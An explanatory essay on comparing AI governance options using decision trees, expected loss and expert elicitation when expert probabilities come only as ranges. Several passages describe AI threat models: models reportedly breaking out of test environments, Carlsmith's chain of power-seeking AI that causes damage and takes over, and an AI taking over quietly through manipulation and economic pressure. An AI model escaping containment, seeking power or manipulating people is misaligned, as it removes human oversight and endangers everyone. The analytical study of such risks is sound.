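# Comparing AI governance options when expert probabilities are only ranges

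## The choice among AI policies and what a probability range means

AI governance is the body of laws, agreements and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. In 2026 much of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, and a few very large harms: a model helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a major cyberattack without supervision, or escapes its developer's control. Governments have to choose policies before such a catastrophe has happened, so they have no past cases from which to estimate its probability. They can ask experts for judgments, but careful experts tend to give ranges ("somewhere between one in a thousand and one in twenty"), and different experts' ranges may barely overlap. An analyst can use decision analysis, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, to work out which policy comes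 out ahead under which probabilities, though it cannot supply the probabilities themselves. A government can then see which of the experts' disagreements matter to its choice.

### The options in late 2026

An option is any one of the policies under comparison, including leaving things as they are. At the end of 2026 the lightest option under discussion is a voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promises to monitor its models, run an internal team that checks the monitoring, work with an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord is not a law, and it names no common auditor or test method. Illinois went further in July and became the first US state to require outside audits. Under its law, frontier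 developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A first violation can cost them up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million. The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August. It can evaluate general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots), restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The most drastic proposal is to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea; Trump replied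 that the US cannot let China take the lead, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Several of these have developed further since October. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that on 3 December the companies behind the accord agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. On 6 November the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had broken out of their test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Formal investigations may open in December or January, though this comes from unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και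 Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. In Washington, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. One of the two lawmakers who wrote the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on transparency, audits and incident reporting, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A comprehensive federal law still looks some way off. Two of the three speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December did not expect one within a year, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

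With these changes, the baseline for comparing US policies includes some safety measures. California's frontier law has applied since January 2026, New York's starts in January 2027, and the companies in the accord have promised to hire auditors whatever Congress does. An analyst who compares a federal audit rule with no measures at all would credit the rule with safety that other measures already bring.

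The laws quantify the harm that counts as catastrophic but not its likelihood. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. California and New York use the same definition, and Anthropic's draft has the same two thresholds. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. In CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative who defends the audits, asks for candour about the possible harms and about "what the probabilities are", but nobody can give him those probabilities.

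### Expected loss

If somebody could, the standard way to compare options would be expected loss: multiply each possible loss by its probability, add up the products, and add the cost of the option. The option with the lowest total wins. Take an invented case. One kind of AI incident would do $100 billion of damage, and under present rules it has a 2% chance of happening in the next five years. Mandatory audits would halve that chance and cost $0.5 billion over the same period. In billions of dollars:

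- No new rule: 0.02 × 100 = 2.0
- Mandatory audits: 0.01 × 100 + 0.5 = 1.5

At the first expert's 2%, audits have the lower expected loss by half a billion. If a second, equally qualified expert puts the chance at 0.2%, the expected loss is 0.2 billion without audits and 0.6 billion with them, so doing nothing is better. The two options tie at 1%. The formula doesn't help us decide which expert to believe. If we average their estimates, the choice of average determines the policy, though probably nobody intended it to. The ordinary average is 1.1%, which slightly favours audits. The geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers' product) is also a reasonable average for probabilities this small, but it is about 0.63%, which favours doing nothing.

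The assumption that audits halve the danger is just as open to dispute. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, told CBS News that nobody has done this type of audit before, and that it could become "a security blanket". Her organisation has an interest in saying so. Still, the Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the act, including the safety framework that the developer wrote for itself, and a developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model. Didech argues that without an outsider, the companies both write the plans and decide whether they are good enough. Both points seem right, but neither gives a figure for how much audits reduce the danger. If audits cut the chance of the incident by only a fifth, their expected loss is 0.016 × 100 + 0.5 = 2.1, which is higher than the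 expected loss from doing nothing, even if the more worried expert has the probability right.

Cost estimates are no more certain than the probabilities. CCIA's chief economist estimates that a federal law overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, because he expects the law to speed up AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

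For more familiar hazards, counting past events settles many such disagreements. Insurers, for example, know roughly how many houses burn down each year. Baker Botts found no AI catastrophes on the Illinois scale in the incident reports that leading laboratories have disclosed, but so few years without one are compatible with both a 2% and a 0.2% probability. Lesser incidents do happen, but regulators cannot count them reliably. ECO reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology, told journalists in Lisbon that her officials receive incident reports but lack an overall view. She said that they have learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their systems are doing. Even with a complete count, someone would still have to judge how often an escape from a test environment turns into a disaster.

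### Randomness, ignorance and deep uncertainty

A person may be unable to predict an outcome because it is random or because they lack information about it. A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the difference with a die. You are about to roll it and have seen only three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three faces, you might put the chance of a star at 1/3. The evidence guarantees a chance of at least 1/6, because you know of one star. The chance could be as high as 4/6, because all three unseen faces could have stars too. CSET calls the lower figure Belief and the upper one Plausibility.

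Studying the die cannot make the roll less random, but it can reduce your ignorance about the three hidden faces. If you look at one more face and find a star, the chance of rolling a star must lie between 2/6 and 4/6. If you find a blank, it lies between 1/6 and 3/6. Once you have seen all six faces, the range shrinks to a single probability, though you still cannot say what the next roll will bring. The answer 1/3 is useful to someone who must bet at once and needs one number. But it assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, and a listener who hears only "1/3" cannot tell that half the die was out of sight.

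CSET thinks AI risk comes much more from ignorance than from randomness. That seems right, given how little anyone can count. It is also partly good news, because a government can pay to learn some of what is unknown before it chooses a policy.

The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations in which people can measure the chances and "uncertainty" for those in which they cannot. Later policy work broadened the idea. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) applies the term "deep uncertainty" to problems in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. The problem may therefore be unknown probabilities, as it was for Knight, or uncertainty about what an action would cause. The dispute over a slowdown is at least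 partly about what it would cause. Amodei expects slower development to make the world safer, and Trump expects it to give China the lead. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on the probability of every technical failure.

Robert Lempert, who wrote the RAND paper, argues that policy advice built on predictions can "undermine trust and hinder good decisions" under such conditions. The audit example suggests how this could happen, because whoever picks between 2% and 0.2% in effect picks the policy, so both camps will fight over the forecast. Lempert would rather analysts use several models at once and look for solutions that work across them. RAND has used this approach for water supply, energy and coastal protection. That record is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the approach will work as well for AI policy, which has nothing comparable to the tested physical models of rivers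 or coastlines that planners in those fields can usually start from.

### Three things that go by the name of a range

A range seems the natural replacement for a single probability that looks too confident, but people use the word "range" for three things that behave quite differently. The half-seen die can illustrate all three.

One kind of range is an expert's interval for an unknown quantity. Someone about to roll the die 60 times might give a range of 8 to 42 for the number of stars and be 90% sure that the count will fall inside it. After the 60 rolls, everyone will know whether it did, and after many such intervals, they will know whether the expert's "90% sure" can be trusted.

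A probability range can also mean the spread of best guesses among experts. If ten people see the same three faces and each estimates the chance of a star, all ten may well answer 1/3. The spread is then zero, yet they know no more about the hidden faces than one of them would alone. The spread measures disagreement, which depends on whom the organisers invite and can shrink because the experts have all read the same paper.

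Another kind of range is the set of probabilities that the evidence does not rule out, which for the die runs from 1/6 to 4/6. Only this kind is a probability range in the strict sense, with a lower and an upper value for a probability where a single value would be more precise than the evidence supports. It has no confidence level, such as 90%, attached to it, and its midpoint has no special status. For the die, the midpoint is 5/12, which can't be the true probability because one and a half of the hidden faces would need to have stars. New evidence can narrow the range, but having more people look at the old evidence cannot, unless one of them notices something the others missed. The limits for the die follow from counting faces. For AI, somebody has to judge which values the evidence excludes, so the limits are less firm than they look. A range of 0 to 100% would always include the right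 value, but it would not help anyone choose a policy.

Confusing the spread of experts' best guesses with the range of probabilities that the evidence allows can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose a ministry asks five experts for the probability of the $100 billion incident, and they answer 1.5%, 2%, 2%, 2.5% and 3%. The ministry reports to the minister that the probability is "between 1.5% and 3%". The minister's staff know that audits, at the cost and effect assumed earlier, are better than doing nothing whenever the probability is above 1%. Since the whole range is above 1%, they conclude that audits are better whatever the true probability is. But the ministry asked only for best guesses. Suppose that all five experts, if asked for the lowest and highest values that the evidence allows, would have said 0.2% and 10%. Audits would be $0.4 billion worse than doing nothing at 0.2%, and $4.5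 billion better at 10%. The minister therefore wrongly believes that the experts have ruled out a loss. The case for audits may still be good, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, but that is a judgment somebody has to defend.

An analyst keeps the ranges separate from the start and first lays out the choice as a tree of options, events and losses. Experts then give ranges for the uncertain branches under a documented procedure. The analyst combines their answers without hiding the disagreement and calculates each option's expected loss across the full ranges. Some options will perform tolerably across almost all of the ranges, and others only if one particular assumption holds. If the choice depends on such an assumption, it is the first thing to test before a law is signed.

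## Laying out the decision as a tree

A decision tree is a diagram of a choice and the events that could follow it, in the order they would happen. It starts at a decision node, usually a square, with one branch for each option. After that come chance nodes, usually circles, for events that the decision-maker does not control. Each branch from a chance node has a probability. The branches must cover everything that could happen at that node without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to 1. Every path through the tree ends in an outcome, and every outcome has a loss.

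### An invented example

The audit example used a single probability to cover every step between a new model and a disaster. A tree can split that probability into parts that different people know something about. Suppose a government has to choose a policy for the coming year. It can leave safety testing voluntary, make testing mandatory with the power to block a release, or halt frontier development. All numbers in this example are invented, and costs and losses are in billions of dollars.

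| Option | Cost | Chance *r* that a dangerous model is released without adequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | 0 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Mandatory testing with power to block release | 1 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Halt | 10 | 0 to 0.05 |

Every option leads to the same chance nodes. A new model may have a dangerous capability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The chance of this, *p*, is between 0.05 and 0.30. If the model has the capability, the developer may release it without adequate safeguards, with a chance *r* that depends on the policy. Even under a halt, *r* could be as high as 0.05, because a developer might evade the halt. After such a release, the chance of severe harm, *s*, is between 0.01 and 0.10. The loss is then 1,000 (a trillion dollars).

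Each option has four possible endings, and only the one with severe harm brings the loss of 1,000. Its probability is *p* × *r* × *s*, so the expected loss is 1,000 × *p* × *r* × *s* plus the option's cost. An engineer who tests models may know enough to estimate *p*, a former regulator to estimate *r* and a biosecurity specialist to estimate *s*, so none of them has to judge the whole chain.

The shape of the tree is also an assumption. In this tree, the policy affects only *r*. Someone who thinks a halt would also lead to fewer dangerous models, or that mandatory tests would give hospitals and police useful warning, would let *p* or *s* differ between the options too.

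### Questions that somebody can settle

Before experts can give a range for *p*, they need to know what counts as a dangerous capability. If one expert is thinking of a model that explains textbook virology and another of a model that designs new viruses, their ranges will differ even if they agree on how likely each capability is. A usable question needs a date, a threshold and a way to settle the answer.

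*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use forecasts, shows how much work it takes to turn a worry into a question that can be settled. One expert they interviewed worried that an extinction-level virus might be physically possible and that small groups might get the technology to make one. Nobody could say on a given day whether that had come true, so the researchers wrote a question about a panel of experts in virology and synthetic biology. By 2030, will at least 60% of the panel agree that someone can deliberately create such a pathogen, or probably will be able to within 70 years, and will at least 30% agree that it could probably be done for less than $5 million? Anyone can settle this by running the survey, but it only measures what the panel believes, and the panel could be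 wrong. FRI's question writers therefore looked for cases in which the answer would be yes although the feared thing had not happened, or no although it had.

In the invented example, the threshold for severe harm needs a careful definition. An expert with the Illinois law's $1 billion threshold in mind would estimate the probability of a loss a thousand times smaller than the one in the tree, and *s* would be far too high. "Adequate safeguards" is probably even harder to define. One solution is to name an auditor in advance and let the auditor decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

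### Shorter ways to draw a large tree

The example tree is small because most of its branches end early. If a problem has ten yes-or-no events and every combination matters, a full tree has 1,024 endings for each option. An influence diagram avoids this by showing each decision, uncertain quantity and loss only once, with arrows showing what depends on what. In the example, arrows run from the policy and the capability to the release, from the release to the harm, and from the harm and the policy to the total loss.

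A Bayesian network is a similar diagram for the uncertain events, with a table of probabilities at each one. The table has a row for every combination of the events that point to it. If none of the ten events depends directly on more than two others, each table needs at most four probabilities, so 40 are enough for the whole network. Without that restriction, an analyst would need 1,023. The network needs fewer probabilities because it leaves out arrows. Each missing arrow is a claim that one event has no direct influence on another, so experts should check these claims as carefully as the numbers.

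*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces these diagrams to nuclear engineering and the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study's engineers used event trees, which run forward from a first failure through the safety systems that might catch it, and fault trees, which run backward from the disaster and join its possible causes with "and" and "or". The chance nodes in the invented example form an event tree. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, like Bayesian networks for AI because analysts can update them as new test results or incidents come in. But they warn that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply good values for all the probability tables.

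A diagram can be useful before it has any numbers. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applied fault trees and influence diagrams to AI that far surpasses humans, partly to identify early events to watch and points where people could intervene. Two officials who disagree about a policy can at least use a diagram to find the node they disagree about.

### Trees that researchers have built for AI risk

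FRI's conditional trees link events to a forecaster's probability of one final event, in this case that AI causes human extinction by 2100 (defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive). The trees have no decision node. FRI interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. In about an hour, each interviewee named events at successive dates that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would raise their estimate of extinction the most. A few who started with very high estimates looked instead for events that would lower them. FRI's staff turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each of a shortlist of 13, which included two questions from a forecasting website. Eleven experts also answered part of the shortlist.

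The researchers rated the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of the final event. A question scores low if it is about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen, or a likely event that wouldn't change anyone's estimate. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on public forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best popular question would have removed 0.28% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The best interview question, about AI systems killing more than a million people and the world failing to respond effectively, would have removed 6.34%.

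The case for interviewing experts looks fairly good, at least compared with picking whatever is popular. The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. None of the differences between questions on the shortlist was statistically significant. A question about AI systems locking large numbers of people out of their money, elections or other basic services ranked second, at 3.55%. Most of that score comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%.

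The two groups also started with different estimates of the probability of extinction, averaging about 17% among the experts and 0.25% among the superforecasters. The most informative question for the experts was whether, by 2070, there would be an AI that was both generally capable and aligned (reliably doing what people intend). The superforecasters ranked it in the middle of the list. Since all the experts were worried and all the superforecasters sceptical, nobody can tell whether training, forecasting skill or prior opinion explains the difference.

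Rating questions one at a time leaves out how events combine, so it does not produce a full tree. The researchers therefore asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction was 0.94%. It rose to 6.21% if the answers to both the pathogen question and the question about a million deaths were yes, which they gave a 2.82% chance. Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their overall estimates since the earlier survey. This was either because of events in the meantime or because thinking through the combinations changed their minds, which would mean that drawing a tree can change the judgments it is supposed to record.

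The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) started from the disagreements about AI risk. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah into a map of the main hypotheses about catastrophic AI risk and the links between them, with software that can take in probability estimates. Project members also tested among themselves an exercise in which people sort AI terms into groups, since experts who understand a term differently would otherwise answer different questions without noticing. Such maps take a lot of work to build. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents software that extracts probabilistic models from written arguments, though these models would still lack any branch that the writer forgot.

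Martin, Chrisman and Englander, in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, built a numerical model for MTAIR in Analytica, a program for influence diagrams. It follows a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided the danger into six steps:

1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and have advanced capabilities.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
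3. Systems that do not seek power against human wishes are much harder to build than useful ones that do.
4. Developers deploy power-seeking systems anyway, and these cause great damage.
5. People fail to stop them from taking over.
6. The takeover destroys humanity's potential or severely curtails it.

Carlsmith's numbers multiply out to about 5%. The model also includes answers from researchers who reviewed his report. Their median was 9.15%, but their results varied enormously. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps. Two people who accept the same steps can use the tree to find where they disagree, but it is much less useful to someone who would have drawn a different tree.

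Martin, Chrisman and Englander also have more practical hopes, based on a dispute among 22 organisations over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After decades of deadlock, a model turned the discussion to specific assumptions, 20 of the organisations agreed on one plan, and California made it law. This is their own account, and oil platforms are things people can inspect, but the case is still a good reason to try a similar model.

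### Missing branches

In the invented example, harm occurs only after a model is released. But models have already broken out of their test environments, and a thief could steal a model that its developer never meant to release. Leaving out those paths gives them a probability of zero.

If such an escape were equally likely under all three options, it would add the same amount to each expected loss and leave the ranking unchanged. Omitting it matters when the choice of policy changes its probability. Suppose mandatory testing leads developers to keep dangerous models in their laboratories longer, which raises the chance of a trillion-dollar escape by a tenth of a percentage point. That adds 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 to the expected loss, as much as the assumed cost of the whole testing regime.

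Carlsmith's chain has gaps of this kind. At a workshop on the Analytica model, discussed in Martin, Chrisman and Englander's article, participants imagined an AI that takes over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. Such an AI might never cause the trillion dollars of damage that the chain treats as a step toward takeover. Participants also imagined disasters caused by rapid social or technological change, without any AI seeking power.

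A list of what must go wrong for disaster to happen understates the risk if its author forgets a route to disaster. Some researchers instead list everything that must go right for humanity to survive, but this overstates the risk if they forget ways humanity could survive even if some of those things go wrong. Martin, Chrisman and Englander suggest building both kinds of model and comparing them.

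Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but according to Jackson and colleagues, nobody can do this for general-purpose AI in open-ended environments. They describe a method that searches forward from what a system can do and backward from each kind of harm. After such a search, it makes sense to add a branch for "something else". Its probability will be little more than a guess, but writing it down lets people challenge it.

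Adding branches can inflate the total probability. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that when many routes are summed, a small overestimate in each can add up to a large one. Ten routes at 3% each total 30%, but if the right figure for each is 1%, the total should be at most 10%. Summing also counts any overlap between routes more than once, so the branches at a node must be mutually exclusive.

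### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying along a path is correct only if each probability assumes that everything earlier on the path has happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *The multiple stage fallacy* that people often forget to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. He cites the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and his first Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. Once Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver never considered how much seeing Trump clear the first few hurdles would change his view of him. Yudkowsky is right that the probabilities should be conditional,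 though one failed forecast doesn't prove that the mistake is common.

A long chain can still produce a substantial probability, so distrusting every long chain, as some people do, goes too far. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of seven steps and gets less than 1% for AI that transforms the world by 2043. Using the same steps, it gets about 41% for 2100. Long chains are more of a problem when people avoid high probabilities. Anyone who never gives a step more than 0.8 will give a ten-step event at most an 11% chance, whatever the event is.

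The dependence can change a policy comparison. In the invented example, *s* is the same under voluntary and mandatory testing. But the dangerous models that are still released under mandatory testing may come from unusually reckless developers, or may be dangerous in ways that the tests missed. Harm could then be more likely after such a release than after one under voluntary testing, and mandatory testing would do less good than you would expect from its lower *r* alone. To account for this, analysts can describe the earlier steps to the expert and then ask for *s* separately under each option.

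The uncertainties about *p* and *s* may also go together. Suppose there are two equally credible views of AI. On the alarming view, *p* is 0.30 and *s* is 0.10, so their product is 0.03. On the reassuring view they are 0.05 and 0.01, and the product is 0.0005. The average of the two products is about 0.0153. An analyst who first averages *p* (0.175) and *s* (0.055) and then multiplies gets only 0.0096, more than a third too low. The general rule is

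E[*ps*] = E[*p*] × E[*s*] + cov(*p*, *s*)

where E stands for the average and the covariance, cov, is positive when high values of *p* tend to come with high values of *s*. Martin, Chrisman and Englander give this rule and concede that the covariances in their own model are probably not zero, but they treat the steps as independent anyway. An analyst can do better by multiplying each view's numbers before averaging, or by adding a node for whatever *p* and *s* both depend on, such as how fast AI capabilities are growing.

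### When the disaster comes before the policy

Suppose a ministry asks experts, "How likely is severe harm by 2030 if the government adopts a halt?" Governments often take drastic measures after something has gone badly wrong, so a forecaster who assumes a halt will also assume that something frightening has probably happened, and will raise the estimate of harm. The higher estimate is a correct answer to the question, but it doesn't show how the halt itself changes the risk.

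A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an incident that reveals AI to be more dangerous than most people thought. After such an incident, the chance of severe harm is 20% without a halt and 10% with one. If there is no incident, it is 1% without a halt and 0.5% with one. So a halt cuts the risk in half either way. But the government imposes a halt in 60% of cases after an incident and in only 2% of cases otherwise. The probability of severe harm is therefore about 7.8% when the government imposes a halt and 1.8% when it doesn't. A halt imposed regardless of incidents would lower the chance of severe harm from 2.9% to 1.45%, but a minister who mistook the 7.8% and 1.8% figures for the effect of the policy would think a halt makes severe harm about four times as likely.

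In the FRI study, McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, and their interviewers did not ask about causes. That is fine for finding warning signs, but one answer would mislead anyone who read it causally. The superforecasters, on average, thought extinction about a fifth *less* likely if there was still no capable and aligned AI by 2070. The researchers' explanation is that a world without aligned general AI may well have no general AI at all. Read as cause and effect, the answer would suggest that governments could reduce the risk by preventing anyone from solving alignment.

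The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a mathematical framework, the do-calculus, for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions. For a policy in a network, the basic idea is to set the policy by hand and delete all the arrows leading into it, so that past incidents no longer influence whether there is a halt. An interviewer can do much the same by asking, "Suppose that on 1 January the government draws lots among the three policies and the halt wins. How likely is severe harm by 2030?" Because the draw has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, the expert has no reason to assume that an incident came first.

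## Asking one expert for a range

For AI, most of the numbers in the tree have to come from people. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed, documented procedure for getting quantities or probabilities from experts. It usually begins with each expert working alone. Even in group methods such as Delphi and IDEA, experts normally make separate estimates before they see each other's answers.

In the testing example, *p* is the chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. The government could define that capability through a trial in which 100 volunteers with no laboratory training use the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for the hardest steps in making a biological weapon. Hardly anyone succeeds without the model. If 30 or more volunteers succeed with it, the model counts as dangerous. An interviewer can then ask an engineer who tests models how many volunteers will succeed, and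 work out *p* from the answer.

### Preparing the expert

In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Granger Morgan says an elicitation should cover every major school of thought in a field, rather than sample a population as an opinion poll does. Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has interviewed experts in this way on topics from climate change to small nuclear reactors. Seniority is a poor guide to which experts to invite. *Predicting Experimental Results* compares academics' forecasts with the results of experiments, and finds that full professors were if anything less accurate than assistant professors, and that researchers with more citations did no better than others. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing people who know the subject over people trained in probability, and asking about things they might observe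 directly, which would include the number of successful volunteers.

The briefing defines what the question covers. Morgan teaches this with the example of a colleague's drive to the airport, specifying normal traffic with no major accidents, ice storms or presidential motorcades. A policy analysis still needs a separate branch for anything the briefing excludes. For example, if the engineer assumes that the volunteers use a model with its safeguards on, people who remove the safeguards belong on another branch.

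The organisers also send each expert a written evidence file, mainly to counter availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. An engineer who spent last week on an alarming test will otherwise give that test too much weight. Morgan sometimes also gives experts a set of cards, each naming a factor that may affect the quantity. The experts sort the cards once by how strongly each factor affects the quantity and again by how much it adds to the uncertainty. The two orders can differ, because a factor may strongly affect the quantity and yet be well understood.

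*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop on AI and cybercrime. The researchers prepared an evidence file on each of five hacking exercises. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts imagined a language model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read the file, estimate the chance that a criminal group would succeed in making malware with the model, and briefly write down their reasons. The researchers later excluded two experts' answers because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misunderstood the question. This was a serious loss, since only seven people had answered every question, and a proper practice round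 might have prevented it.

An evidence file can introduce anchoring, a bias in which people start from a first number and adjust it too little. Everyone at the workshop was first told that forecasters in another study had put the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts then estimated 30% to 35% with the models of the time. Those models may have helped only slightly, or the experts may have stayed too close to 25%. The researchers needed a baseline to measure the increase, but an interviewer could ask for the expert's own baseline before revealing anyone else's.

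Next, the engineer answers practice questions. They might give 90% intervals for ten results of past AI tests and find that only five of the intervals contain the right answer. A well-calibrated person's 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time, so such a person would do that badly less than twice in a thousand attempts. Training and feedback of this kind have reduced overconfidence in experiments, and most people probably find their own score more persuasive than a lecture about bias.

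### Why the first range is usually too narrow

People often give ranges that are too narrow, and this overconfidence is one of the best documented errors in human judgment. In 21 studies summarised by Morgan, with more than 10,000 questions, the truth should have fallen outside people's ranges only 2% of the time but clearly did so more often. Physicists made the same mistake with the speed of light. For over two decades, the confidence intervals around its recommended value did not include the best value known today.

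Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people for numbers such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Each person gave a low and a high estimate, and was supposed to be a stated percentage sure that the answer lay between them. The ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. Part of this overconfidence came from inconsistency, because when a person's ranges are too wide on some questions and too narrow on others, the narrow ranges miss more correct answers than the wide ones gain. But it came mainly from ranges that were too narrow overall. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers and stated their confidence.

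How the interviewer asks also matters. The interviewer can ask for one range that the expert is 80% sure of, or ask separately for a low value that the expert is 90% sure the truth is above and a high value that the expert is 90% sure it is below. Logically these are the same request, since both leave a 10% chance on each side. Yet Soll and Klayman found that people were somewhat less overconfident when they gave the two limits separately. According to Hu and Simmons (2023), Soll and Klayman's explanation is that people search their knowledge twice and find more varied evidence. In one such comparison, reported in an essay co-written by Mandelkern, the single 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time, and the ranges with separate limits did so 57% of the time. The essay treats differences like this as a reason to think that the case for human overconfidence is overstated. That may be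 right as psychology, but both rates are well below 80%, so a ministry that relies on an "80%" range will be misled either way.

Experts give better ranges on questions from their own fields, but those ranges still miss the truth too often. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies. In two of them, 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and in the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time. This is much better than in earlier research, but the people and questions were different too, so the method may not explain all of the improvement.

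Speirs-Bridge and colleagues also compared two formats. In the first, experts gave a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess for a confidence level the researchers had chosen, such as 80%. In the second, which had four steps, experts gave the same three values without a set level, then stated how confident they were that the truth lay between the limits. The four-step format did better by 0.61 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the advantage could be tiny.

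Many interviewers ask for the best guess last so that the expert does not anchor on it. This is standard advice, including from Morgan, but there is little evidence for it. In experiments that varied the order, the ranges were about equally wide and missed the truth about equally often, and the best guesses were at most slightly more accurate when they came last. In *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), people who wrote down a best guess first even gave better calibrated ranges. Challenging the extremes of the expert's range seems more useful. Morgan's colleague first puts the longest possible drive to the airport at 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and he ends up at 65 minutes.

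### Four ways to put the question

The table shows how the engineer might answer the same question in four common formats. The answers are invented and describe roughly the same beliefs.

| Format | What the engineer states | Answer (successful volunteers out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-point | Lowest and highest realistic values, best guess, confidence that the truth lies between the limits | 11 and 32, best guess 18, 70% sure |
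| Percentiles | Values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below | 9, 18 and 36 |
| Bisection | A value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, then values that split each half equally | 18, then 14 and 24 |
| Roulette | 20 chips spread over bins, each chip worth 5% | 2 chips below 10, 10 chips for 10–19, 5 for 20–29, 2 for 30–39, 1 for 40 or more |

The four-point question is probably the easiest for someone who has never thought in percentiles. The percentile format gives the analyst the limits directly, but the expert needs an intuitive sense of a 5% chance. Bisection and roulette belong to the Sheffield framework, a set of elicitation procedures associated with the statistician Anthony O'Hagan. Bisection uses only judgments of "equally likely", which most people find natural, but its questions stay near the middle of the range, so the analyst learns little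 about the extremes that matter most for a catastrophe.

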